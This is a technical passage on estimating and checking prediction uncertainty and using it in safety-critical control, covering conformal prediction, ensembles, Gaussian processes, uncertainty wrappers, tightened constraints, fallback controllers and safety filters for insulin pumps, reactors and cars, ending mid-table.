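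Medtronic also used virtual patients and compared their results with those of real patients from its clinical studies. The algorithm had not changed since an earlier clearance, and according to the FDA documents on Innolitics, the agency had already reviewed all the clinical evidence.

The entries do not show whether either product contains a learned model. Adaptive control may mean only that the software updates a few settings from a patient's recent data, which many engineers would not call machine learning. For safety, whether the software counts as machine learning matters less than what it can change. An assessor should ask which settings adapt, how quickly and within what limits, because a week of faulty sensor readings could make later doses worse even after someone replaces the sensor.

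### Changing a device after clearance

A device maker normally needs a new 510(k) submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process took 176 days for Omnipod's new target. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes in advance, so the maker can introduce them without another submission if it follows the plan.

Under the FDA's final guidance of August 2025, a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For a retrained glucose predictor, the protocol would specify the new data, the training method, the tests, the pass marks and how the update reaches users. The device must keep its intended use. A plan could therefore cover retraining on more data from the same kinds of patients,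 but extending a pump to pregnant patients would normally need a new submission, as it did for Control-IQ+.

The maker should fix the pass marks before the first test, as with any safety target. The protocol should also limit how many retrained versions the maker tries, or require new data for the final test.

Medtronic's plan is narrower. It covers connecting SmartGuard to additional devices, and there is no mention of retraining in the Innolitics record. However, a new sensor can shift the distribution of the algorithm's inputs even if the algorithm stays the same. If the new sensor reads 10 mg/dL higher than the old one, a pump set to suspend insulin at a forecast of 70 mg/dL will not suspend it until the forecast based on the old sensor would have been about 60. The test protocol should measure such differences while glucose is low or falling quickly, because the sensors could match well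 on average and still differ under those conditions.

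## Producing an uncertainty estimate and checking it on test data

The rules for plants, vehicles and medical devices mostly let developers choose how a predictor expresses its uncertainty. Developers can train the predictor to output a spread as well as a value, compare the predictions of several models fitted to the same data, or use past errors to set the width of an interval. These methods differ in how much computation they need and which kinds of uncertainty they leave out. All of them need data that resemble the conditions of use.

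### Training a network to predict its own spread

The simplest method gives a neural network two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For each training case with true value y, training minimizes

ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

If a glucose forecast is wrong by 20 mg/dL, this penalty is 4.3 with σ = 10, 3.5 with σ = 20 and 3.8 with σ = 40. Training therefore pushes σ toward the typical size of the error for similar inputs. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is μ ± 1.645σ. Each forecast requires only one run of the network, so the method takes hardly more computation than predicting a single number. But σ covers only the noise in the data, not uncertainty about the model. σ also tends to be too small if the network has memorized its training cases, because the errors on those cases are smaller than the errors on new ones.

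Quantile regression estimates the limits of an interval directly, without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. For a 90% interval, the developer trains the model to output a lower limit with 5% of true values below it and an upper limit with 5% above it. For the upper limit, the training loss is 0.95 for each unit by which the true value is above the limit and 0.05 for each unit by which it is below. This loss is lowest when 5% of the training values are above the limit. The interval can be lopsided, which suits glucose after a meal, and the method takes little compute to run. It is less reliable for rare events, since a limit that the true value should exceed once in 1,000 cases depends on very few training cases. The lower limit can also end up above the upper one.

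A pedestrian predictor outputs a probability instead of a range, and these probabilities are often too extreme. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that image classifiers and language models were best calibrated early in training. Further training improved accuracy only slightly and made the models overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's score by a constant fitted on separate data. For the simple classifier described earlier, dividing a score of 2 by 2 lowers the probability that the pedestrian will step out from 88% to 73%. Xie and colleagues note that such corrections perform poorly under distribution shift.

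### Comparing models that fit the same data

A Gaussian process calculates its ignorance from the distance to the training data. The developer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. The variance of the estimate at a new input x is

k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ.

Here k(x, x) is the variance at x without any data, K holds the kernel values between the training inputs, kₓ holds those between x and the training inputs, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The second term is the reduction in variance from the training data.

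Suppose the butane content in a column varies with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the laboratory error is 0.5 points. One laboratory result reduces the standard deviation of the estimate to about 1 point if the butane content when the sample was taken has a correlation of 0.9 with the present content. If the correlation is only 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 2 points.

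The computing time for the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of results, and the memory grows with the square. A thousand laboratory results need about 8 megabytes, but a year of five-minute glucose readings would need about 88 gigabytes. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) also warns that the uncertainty is sound only if the developer has specified the kernel, noise and prior assumptions well, and that some error in them is nearly certain in practical chemistry models. For instance, a kernel fitted to steady operation may imply smooth changes, but a flooding column changes abruptly.

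An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts. The variance of its forecast is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means. If three networks forecast 110, 120 and 130 mg/dL, each with σ = 10, the variance is 100 + 67 = 167 and the standard deviation is about 13. The developer has to train and run every network, and the networks may all make the same mistake because they learned from the same records.

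Dropout sampling imitates a set of separately trained networks using only one, so it takes less computation. The software repeats each prediction many times with a different random set of the network's units switched off, and uses the spread of the results as the estimate of uncertainty about the model. That spread depends partly on how many units the developer chooses to switch off, so it may not match the true uncertainty.

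*Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (Ma, Le Ny and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on two soft sensors. One estimates a raw material in a simulated penicillin fermentation, and the other estimates carbon monoxide in a real ammonia plant. The table shows the average gap between stated and observed coverage, in percentage points.

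| Method | Penicillin simulation | Ammonia plant |
|---|---|---|
| One network with mean and variance | 13.3 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble of 64 networks | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Dropout, 64 repeats | 14.2 | 10.6 |
| Ma and colleagues' new sampling method | 4.3 | 0.8 |

On the ammonia data, an ensemble of four networks did about as well as an ensemble of 128, so a small ensemble may be enough. A Bayesian method that treats all network weights as independent had a gap of 4.9 points on penicillin but 9.1 on ammonia, so a ranking of methods from one plant may not hold at another. The gap also varies by chance between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points over five runs of the single network on penicillin.

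The penicillin models were trained on batches without automatic control based on a soft sensor and tested on batches with such control. This shift may help explain the larger gaps, although the two processes also differ in other ways.

### Sizing intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction works with any predictor, because it uses only the predictor's errors. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

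1. Train the predictor on part of the data.
2. Run it on n other cases and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × the target coverage, rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the interval.

With 99 errors and a 90% target, the position is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the half-width of the interval is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 percentage points of butane and the soft sensor estimates 2.1%, the interval runs from 1.7% to 2.5%.

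The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case, it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error, and the interval contains the true value. This holds for any model and any shape of error distribution. A poor predictor gets the same average coverage as a good one, but with wider intervals.

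Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general result for control engineers. If α is the permitted share of misses and no errors are tied, then

1 − α ≤ P(the interval contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Stricter targets need more past errors. The minimum is 9 for a 90% interval, 999 for a 99.9% interval, and 9,999 for a permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the ranked list of errors, and the interval is infinitely wide.

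The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past errors the developer might have collected. With a single set of 99, there is about a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. A larger set or a wider interval reduces this risk. In tests on recorded car journeys, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that split conformal prediction met its average target but not the stricter target of 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets. Variants with an added margin met both.

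*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a statistical version of a stable, controlled process. A plant loses this stability when its feed changes, its equipment wears, or a controller starts to act on the predictions. Methods to correct for distribution shift exist, but they have to be tested in the control loop to see whether they work.

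The basic method gives every prediction the same interval width, even though glucose is harder to predict after a meal than at night. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) describes two ways to vary the width by case. The first divides each past error by the σ that a model gave for that case, takes the 90th smallest ratio q, and uses the interval μ ± qσ. If q is 2.1 instead of 1.645, the model's σ was too small. The second starts with quantile regression and moves both limits outward or inward by an amount calculated from past cases.

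*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) tested quantile regression, dropout and resampled models on medical measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. All three missed the 90% coverage target until the conformal correction was added.

The developer can also limit the error only in the dangerous direction, which for an insulin pump is a glucose forecast that is too high. To do this, the developer takes the 90th percentile of forecast minus actual glucose in past data and subtracts it from each new forecast. This gives a lower limit on glucose, and the true value has about a 10% chance of falling below it.

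**Predicting a whole path.** A car's control system needs predictions of where another vehicle will be at several future times. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates the prediction region for each time separately, so the regions can grow as the forecast extends. But if each region has a 90% chance of containing the vehicle, the chance that all of them do can be lower. With twelve half-second steps, 90% coverage of the whole path can require up to 99.2% coverage at each step.

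Valid regions can also be too large to use. In the tests on recorded car journeys, a simple predictor assumed that each vehicle would keep its speed and direction. The calibrated region around one turning vehicle grew from a radius of about 1 m at 0.5 s to about 27 m at 6 s. It contained the vehicle's true path, but a region that wide would span most city streets and leave the car little room to plan a path.

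### Estimating the error rate from operating conditions

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model that estimates how often the predictor is wrong in the current conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes the method. Developers list conditions that affect the predictor, such as rain, dirt on the lens and the distance to a pedestrian, and measure each one with a sensor or another model. A decision tree then sorts past cases into groups with similar error rates. Developers use new, representative data to estimate each group's error rate, and the wrapper reports an upper bound on that rate at a chosen confidence level. If the predictor was wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases in one group, the observed rate is 2% and the 95% upper bound is about 2.9%. A further check, which can use GPS position, estimates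 the chance that the car has left its operating range.

The developer has to define what counts as wrong. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) tie the uncertainty estimate to one dangerous failure, such as underestimating the grip, and therefore the braking ability, of the vehicle in front. For the pedestrian predictor, "wrong" could mean more than 0.25 s late, which would connect the wrapper directly to the safety target.

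An assessor can read the tree and see why the stated error rate is higher in heavy rain. But the wrapper accounts only for the conditions its developers listed. If they left out phone use, the wrapper assigns people looking at their phones the average error rate of their group, even if the predictor is usually wrong about them.

The tree also has sharp boundaries, so the error rate may jump when the distance to a pedestrian changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m. Gerber and colleagues tested smoother alternatives on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising, but they are slower and harder to interpret.

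Errors often persist from one camera image to the next, so a series of images provides information that a single image does not. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, combined successive predictions of the same traffic sign, which improved both the accuracy of the predictions and the wrapper's uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applied the method to blood samples but left out the check on the operating range because all the samples came from the intended use, which a hospital could not assume for every sample it receives.

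### Which methods suit a plant, a car or a wearable

| | Slow plant | Car | Wearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one prediction | Minutes | Less than 0.1 s | Minutes, on a small processor |
| Data for measuring errors | Few laboratory results | Many images, few dangerous encounters | Many readings, often from few patients |
| Suitable methods | Gaussian process or small ensemble, with conformal correction | One-run network with conformal correction, plus a wrapper | One-run network with conformal correction |

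A plant has time for the slower methods but may not have enough data to set some aside for conformal prediction. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called CV+, which trains the model several times and measures its errors each time on the part of the data left out. Every data point is therefore used for both training and measuring errors. The worst-case guarantee is weaker, at roughly 80% coverage for a 90% target, but actual coverage is usually close to the target.

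Methods that repeat a prediction many times are too slow for cars. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) criticizes Bayesian networks and dropout for this reason. The conformal correction adds almost no running time, because the sorting is done beforehand. A wrapper is also fast, and cars already have sensors for many of the conditions it takes as input.

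A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 99 errors in just over eight hours. That is enough for the formula, but the errors all come from a single night or day, and consecutive errors tend to be similar. The manufacturer should collect errors over weeks and from many patients, then check whether the interval also works for each patient.

### What to measure on test data

The data for checking an interval must be separate from both the training data and the errors used to set its width. The first thing to check is coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. With 200 independent cases and a true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage will usually be between 86% and 94%, so a result of 88% does not prove that the interval is faulty. This range is wider if similar errors tend to follow one another.

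Coverage alone doesn't show whether an interval is narrow enough to be useful. A model that always gives the patient's usual glucose range may be perfectly calibrated, but that range doesn't help predict glucose over the next half hour. Gao and colleagues rate an interval as poor if it is wider than the distance between a product's upper and lower control limits. For the pedestrian predictor, the comparable limit is the 0.25 s margin.

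Calibration error compares stated and observed coverage at several levels:

average calibration error = mean of |observed coverage − stated coverage|.

If the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals cover 44%, 76% and 94% of test cases, coverage falls short by an average of 3.7 percentage points and by at most 6. The average includes levels that the controller may never use. If the controller relies on a 99.9% limit, the developer has to test that limit directly. To run the equivalent test on a predictor that outputs probabilities, the developer groups similar forecasts and checks, for example, that about 20% of the pedestrians given about a 20% chance of stepping out do so.

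Proper scores measure calibration and precision together. A score is proper if stating the true probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected result. The log-likelihood and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a weak test for rare hazards. If low glucose occurs in 1% of cases, always predicting a probability of 1% gives an average score of 0.0099, and always predicting zero gives 0.0100. The log-likelihood penalizes the zero forecast infinitely the first time low glucose occurs.

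Intervals also have a proper score, which for a 90% interval is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside. An interval 40 mg/dL wide that misses the true value by 5 mg/dL scores 140, while one 60 mg/dL wide that contains it scores 60.

### Average coverage can hide upsets

A conformal guarantee does not solve the problem, described earlier, that good average coverage can hide frequent misses in upsets. Suppose a plant runs steadily 95% of the time and has upsets during the other 5%. Its intervals cover 92% of true values in steady running and 52% in upsets. Overall coverage is

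0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 87.4% + 2.6% = 90%.

The intervals meet the guarantee of 90% average coverage, but during an upset the interval given to the controller misses the true value almost half the time. A test with 1,000 cases would include about 50 from upsets, and the interval would miss in about 24 of them. That is enough to reveal the problem, but only if someone counts the upset cases separately.

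Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in five years of data from a plant that makes a chemical for semiconductor production. Their 90% intervals met the target overall, but coverage fell for batches whose quality was near the control limits, especially the upper one. The single-number predictions identified only 1.9% of the batches that ended outside the limits. Flagging every batch whose interval crossed a limit identified about 80%, but they do not say how many good batches this also flagged.

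They think unmeasured variables that affect quality are the most likely cause of the poor coverage. But they grouped the batches by actual quality, and extreme results are more likely to be ones that the inputs could not predict, so part of the drop would occur even with perfect intervals. Grouping this way is useful for estimating how many bad batches the intervals will catch. To find out whether an interval is reliable when the controller uses it, engineers should group cases by something known at that time, such as feed rate or operating mode.

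### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for each patient or plant condition. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, call this conditional coverage and explain why no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data. With continuous measurements, the same input almost never occurs twice, and the outcome at a new input could behave quite differently from the outcomes recorded at nearby inputs. A method that must guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution has to allow for this, which makes its intervals infinitely long on average.

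The problem is easier if the developer assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, because nearby cases then provide information about each other. The developer has to justify this assumption, which is weakest during an abrupt disturbance.

Guaranteeing coverage for every sufficiently large group is not much easier. Barber and colleagues consider 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Giving everyone a 99.5% interval achieves this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 0.5% / 10% = 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to protect every possible group of that size.

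Developers can do better by naming a limited set of groups in advance and applying split conformal prediction to each one separately. This guarantees average coverage within each group as long as the group's old and new cases are exchangeable. In the plant, the intervals would become narrower in steady running and wider in upsets. *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) checked a predictor based on data from wearable motion sensors by comparing its coverage across groups defined by sex and by race and ethnicity.

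Small groups of cases may have too little data for their own interval. If upsets make up 5% of cases, 99 past errors include only about five from upsets, and a 90% interval for upsets needs at least nine. At one laboratory analysis a day, the plant would need about six months, or 180 results, to expect nine. The half-width would then be the largest of the nine errors. If the plant cannot collect enough upset data, it is safer for the controller to enter a fallback mode during upsets than to use the steady-state interval.

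The software also has to recognize the group in time. If it takes ten minutes to detect an upset, the controller uses the narrower interval for those ten minutes. An assessor should therefore ask for coverage just before each detection as well as after it.

### How the methods compared on glucose

Tan and McBeth tested dropout and evidential regression as ways of adding uncertainty estimates to neural network forecasts of glucose. They used data from 25 patients, each covering at least two weeks of everyday life. Every forecast used the previous three hours of glucose, mealtime insulin, carbohydrates and one other measurement, such as heart rate. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, which process the readings in sequence, and a Transformer, which weighs all the earlier readings against each other. They ran each network with dropout, with evidential regression, and without an uncertainty estimate.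 They also included ridge regression, a simple linear method.

An evidential network has four outputs: the forecast and three numbers, α, β and ν, that set the spread. Its total variance is

β/(α − 1) × (1 + 1/ν),

where the 1 in the bracket stands for noise and 1/ν for ignorance about the model. The network needs only one run, which suits a wearable. But the estimate of ignorance is itself a network output, so it may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

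These are the results for forecasts 60 minutes ahead, with heart rate as the additional input. The three networks are Transformers.

| Method | Calibration gap, percentage points | Average forecast error | Low-glucose readings detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without uncertainty | – | 8.6% | 63% |
| Network with dropout | 19 | 8.8% | 72% |
| Evidential network | 1 | 8.1% | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 10 | 10.1% | 88% |

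The evidential network was the best of the four on all three measures. Its uncertainty estimates followed the size of its errors more closely than dropout's did, with a rank correlation of 0.68 against 0.29. Ridge regression detected almost as many low readings as the evidential network despite having the least accurate forecasts, so the detection rate alone is a poor guide. On a measure that also counts false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the evidential network scored 0.85, ridge regression 0.74 and dropout 0.73.

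In Tan and McBeth's tables, dropout's calibration error with the Transformer grew from 9 points at a 30-minute forecast horizon to 19 points at 60 minutes, although they describe calibration error as independent of the horizon.

The comparison also put dropout at a disadvantage. Tan and McBeth trained the dropout networks to minimize squared error and took the intervals from the spread of repeated forecasts. This leaves out the noise in glucose itself, the same omission they criticize in the 2023 forecaster, so the intervals would be too narrow even if dropout measured ignorance perfectly. Ma and colleagues included noise in their dropout models, and dropout still had the largest gap of the methods in their ammonia comparison. The two studies give good reason to avoid uncorrected dropout intervals, but they don't show how dropout would perform after a conformal correction.

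Tan and McBeth did not test ensembles, quantile regression or conformal prediction, or try any model on new patients. They report coverage only for all glucose levels combined, so the 1-point gap could hide poor coverage when glucose is low. The true values came from a single model of glucose sensor, so the intervals describe what that sensor will read and leave out the sensor's own error. The test was open-loop, meaning it used recorded data, so no forecast changed the insulin a patient received.

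## Using the uncertainty to choose the control action

A prediction interval makes a system safer only if the system acts differently when the interval is wide. Suppose the car's predictor becomes unsure whether a person at the curb will step out. If the car slows from 15 m/s to 10 m/s, its stopping distance falls from 26.25 m to 13.3 m. At 30 m from the person's path, the slower car can still stop in time if the prediction is up to 1.67 s late, compared with 0.25 s at the original speed.

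Slowing down is one of five common responses to uncertainty.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit | The estimate is usable and a milder action is available | A reactor runs cooler |
| Slow down | Waiting will bring better information | A car approaches the curb at 10 m/s |
| Hand over to a fallback | The estimate may be wrong, but a simpler controller can keep the system safe | An insulin pump returns to a preset rate |
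| Ask a person | The person has time to act and knows something the system doesn't | An operator orders a laboratory test |
| Ignore the predictor | A fixed worst-case value is good enough, or conditions are outside the operating range | A truck assumes the vehicle ahead can brake as hard as physically possible |

A system can use several of these, for example by tightening a limit when uncertainty is moderate and handing over when it is high.

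### Tightening the limit

Model predictive control, which some automated insulin pumps use, makes uncertainty easy to include. On a chemical reactor, the controller might forecast the temperature over the next 20 minutes under several cooling plans, discard the plans that break a limit, and start the cheapest remaining plan. It plans again every minute.

Suppose the reactor must stay below 180 °C. As in the earlier glucose example, the controller needs a margin that grows with the forecast errors:

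forecast + z × σ ≤ 180,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast error and z sets the size of the margin. This is a tightened constraint. If the errors follow a normal distribution, z = 1.645 gives at least a 95% chance of staying below the limit. Engineers call a requirement with a stated probability like this a chance constraint.

With a forecast of 172 °C, the result depends on σ:

- If σ is 4, the upper value is 172 + 6.6 = 178.6 °C, and the plan passes.
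- If σ is 6, the upper value is 172 + 9.9 = 181.9 °C, and the plan fails. The controller has to find a cooler plan, with a forecast of at most 170.1 °C.

A 5% chance of exceeding the limit is too high for a serious hazard, especially if the cheapest plan is usually the hottest, because the controller will then keep running at the tightened limit. Reducing the chance to 1 in 10,000 requires a z of 3.72, so the forecast can be at most 165.1 °C, even when σ is 4. This figure assumes that the errors are normally distributed far into the tail, where there are few data to check that assumption.

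Engineers can avoid assuming a normal distribution by replacing z × σ with a conformal margin for forecasts that are too low. In *From Uncertain to Safe*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied a conformal margin to a predicted safety score in three control problems, including fluid flow and nuclear fusion. They weighted the past errors to account for the difference between the recorded data and the plans their controller generated. Of the methods they tested, only theirs met all the safety constraints.

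Any such margin depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate. If the predictor reports a σ of 4 but the true σ is 10, the plan at 172 °C has a 21% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 2%. Some methods widen the interval online each time the true value falls outside it. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard version reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe.

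### Covering the whole plan

The 95% applies to one forecast, but the reactor has to stay below 180 °C throughout the 20 minutes. If each of 20 one-minute forecasts has a 5% chance of a dangerous miss and the misses are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Errors in successive minutes are usually similar, which tends to lower this figure, but a designer can't rely on that without evidence.

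The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the 20 steps, leaving 0.25% for each. This raises z from 1.645 to 2.81, so the plan at 172 °C now fails even when σ is 4, because its upper value is 183.2 °C. The correction also means that conformal prediction needs at least 399 past errors for each step, instead of 19.

Engineers can waste less by calculating one score for each recorded run. They divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step, so that the less accurate long-range forecasts don't dominate, and use the largest result as the score. They then choose a margin that is large enough for 95% of runs. Lindemann and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with a target of 95%. The regions produced by dividing the allowance covered 99.4% of whole paths, so they were larger than necessary. The single score produced smaller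 regions, which covered 94.6%.

### Planning once or planning again

An open-loop plan fixes every action at the start, so it depends on long-range forecasts. A closed-loop controller replans after each step. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 2.5 s while avoiding three pedestrians. The permitted chance of a violation was 5% over the whole run.

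Both controllers avoided the pedestrians in the illustrated run, but the open-loop robot took a longer route because the regions around the pedestrians' later positions were large. The closed-loop robot received new forecasts every eighth of a second, which shrank the regions and let it take a more direct route. Across 500 test runs, the average objective value, which penalized high speeds (lower is better), was 414 for the open-loop plan and 367 for the closed-loop one, or 11% less.

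The advantage was greater for a simulated car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians. No open-loop plan for the whole 30 s satisfied the constraints. The closed-loop controller planned 5 s ahead, replanned twice a second and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 4.7%, which is within the 5% limit, but 100 runs are far too few to support a target of 1 in 10,000. The mathematical guarantee does not cover some practical changes to the controller, such as letting it violate a constraint with a penalty. The guarantee also assumes that pedestrians do not react to the car.

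Replanning also makes the margin on the first step the most important for safety, because the controller carries out only that step of each plan. The guarantee therefore requires only the one-step forecasts to be right, provided that a valid plan exists every time. *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) uses the same reasoning to control buildings, but keeps the margins on later steps because they shape the plan. Without them, a car could have a clear path for the next half second and still end up too close to a pedestrian to stop.

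### When no plan passes

Wide intervals can rule out every plan. Suppose the strongest cooling would bring the forecast down to 168 °C, but σ has risen to 10. The upper value is then 184.5 °C, so the controller has no acceptable action. The guarantees in both of Lindemann's papers assume an acceptable action always exists. So does the guarantee in *When Environments Shift* (2026), even though its intervals allow for distribution shift.

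A common solution is to add slack variables, which let the controller exceed a limit for a large penalty in its objective. On the reactor, the controller would then probably apply full cooling, which is sensible, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds. An assessor should ask how often the controller used the slack and by how much it exceeded the limit. If it used the slack more than rarely, the designer should define a fallback, such as shutting off the feed.

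Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, prevent the problem for tasks with a fixed end time by keeping the intervals from earlier forecasts. Suppose the first forecast puts a pedestrian's final position 2 to 6 m from the curb, and a later one puts it 5 to 9 m away. If both are right, the pedestrian will end up 5 to 6 m away, and the robot needs to avoid only that stretch. A controller that uses only the latest forecast would have to abandon an earlier plan to stop at 7 m.

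In their simulated example, a controller that used only the latest forecasts had no valid plan at the second step, while theirs reached the goal. If a plan exists at the start, their method guarantees that one exists at every later step. However, the robot may enter an area where a pedestrian could be according to the newest forecast, because an older forecast ruled it out. This is dangerous if the older forecast was wrong. The stated probability allows for such errors in 10% of runs in their example, but an assessor should ask whether the robot discards an old interval as soon as the pedestrian's movement contradicts it.

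### Switching to a simple controller

A fallback controller can protect against errors that the uncertainty estimate misses. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the system until a decision module transfers control to a simpler one that engineers have verified. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, and doesn't have to do everything the learned one does.

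The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but is too close for any controller to prevent the crash.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose fallback is full braking. The decision module switches to the fallback if the learned controller's next command would leave too little room to stop. The car at 15 m/s needs 26.25 m to stop using its fallback. If the module checks every 0.1 s, the car can travel another 1.5 m before the next check, so the module has to switch when an obstacle is 27.75 m away.

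That calculation assumes a dry road. On the wet road described earlier, the car needs 35.6 m, so a switch at 27.75 m comes too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model. The designer can always assume a wet road, but then the car will often brake unnecessarily. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the safe region for the current conditions and choose among several verified controllers. Their mobile robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

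Verifying a fallback in advance can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification, even when the fallback is itself a neural network. An assessor has to examine the checking software and its model of the system instead of the fallback.

In a real example from fighter aircraft, the main controller was a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. An automatic system then leveled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Physical AI* (2026) states more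 generally that an alarm can't prevent an unsafe action unless some component has the authority to intervene.

A fallback that treated everyone on the curb as an obstacle would make the car brake constantly, so the car still needs either a good prediction of whether a person there will step out or a lower speed.

### Correcting the command

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only the commands that would be unsafe, by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive when the system is safe and zero at the limit. For the reactor, h can be 180 minus the temperature. The filter requires

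rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. This means the temperature may rise quickly when it is far below the limit, but only slowly when it is close.

With γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor at 172 °C may heat up by at most 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 °C a minute. If the learned controller's command would heat it by 0.5 °C a minute, the filter changes nothing, but if the command would heat it by 1.5 °C a minute, the filter reduces the rate to 0.8 °C a minute. The maximum falls to 0.2 °C a minute at 178 °C and to zero at 180 °C.

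In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) add a margin for errors in a learned model of the system. They record the largest model error in each of many runs and use conformal prediction to find a bound that the error in a new run will probably not exceed. If that bound is 0.3 °C a minute, the filter allows a predicted rise of only 0.5 °C a minute at 172 °C, and above 177 °C it requires cooling. The guarantee covers a limited period and assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones.

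The filter also needs enough cooling power. If at 175 °C the reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, cooling can no longer stop the temperature rise, even though h is still positive. The designer then has to define h so that it reaches zero earlier, while full cooling is still enough.

A filter can hide how unsafe the learned controller is. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train controllers to balance a pendulum. When a filter replaced each unsafe command during training and the controller learned from the replacement, the trained controller still gave unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. When training penalized unsafe commands instead, it gave none. An assessor should therefore ask how often the filter intervenes and how the controller behaves in simulation without it.

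Filters can also prevent a system from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies systems that come to rest in the wrong place or repeat the same movement endlessly because of the filter. For instance, a robot might stop in front of an obstacle because its controller keeps steering toward a goal on the other side and the filter keeps canceling the command. The robot stays safe but never reaches its goal, so tests should check both that the system stays within its limits and that it completes its task.

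### Four patterns for using an uncertain estimate

Some controllers need only one uncertain number from a predictor. Groß and colleagues studied a truck that follows another and estimates the leading truck's grip. If the estimate is too low, the leading truck can stop in a shorter distance than expected, and the gap may be too small. Without a predictor, the designer has to assume the highest possible grip, a friction coefficient of 1.1.

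They simulated four patterns at speeds of 60 to 80 km/h with a reaction time of 0.1 s.

| Pattern | How it chooses the grip value | Average gap required |
|---|---|---|
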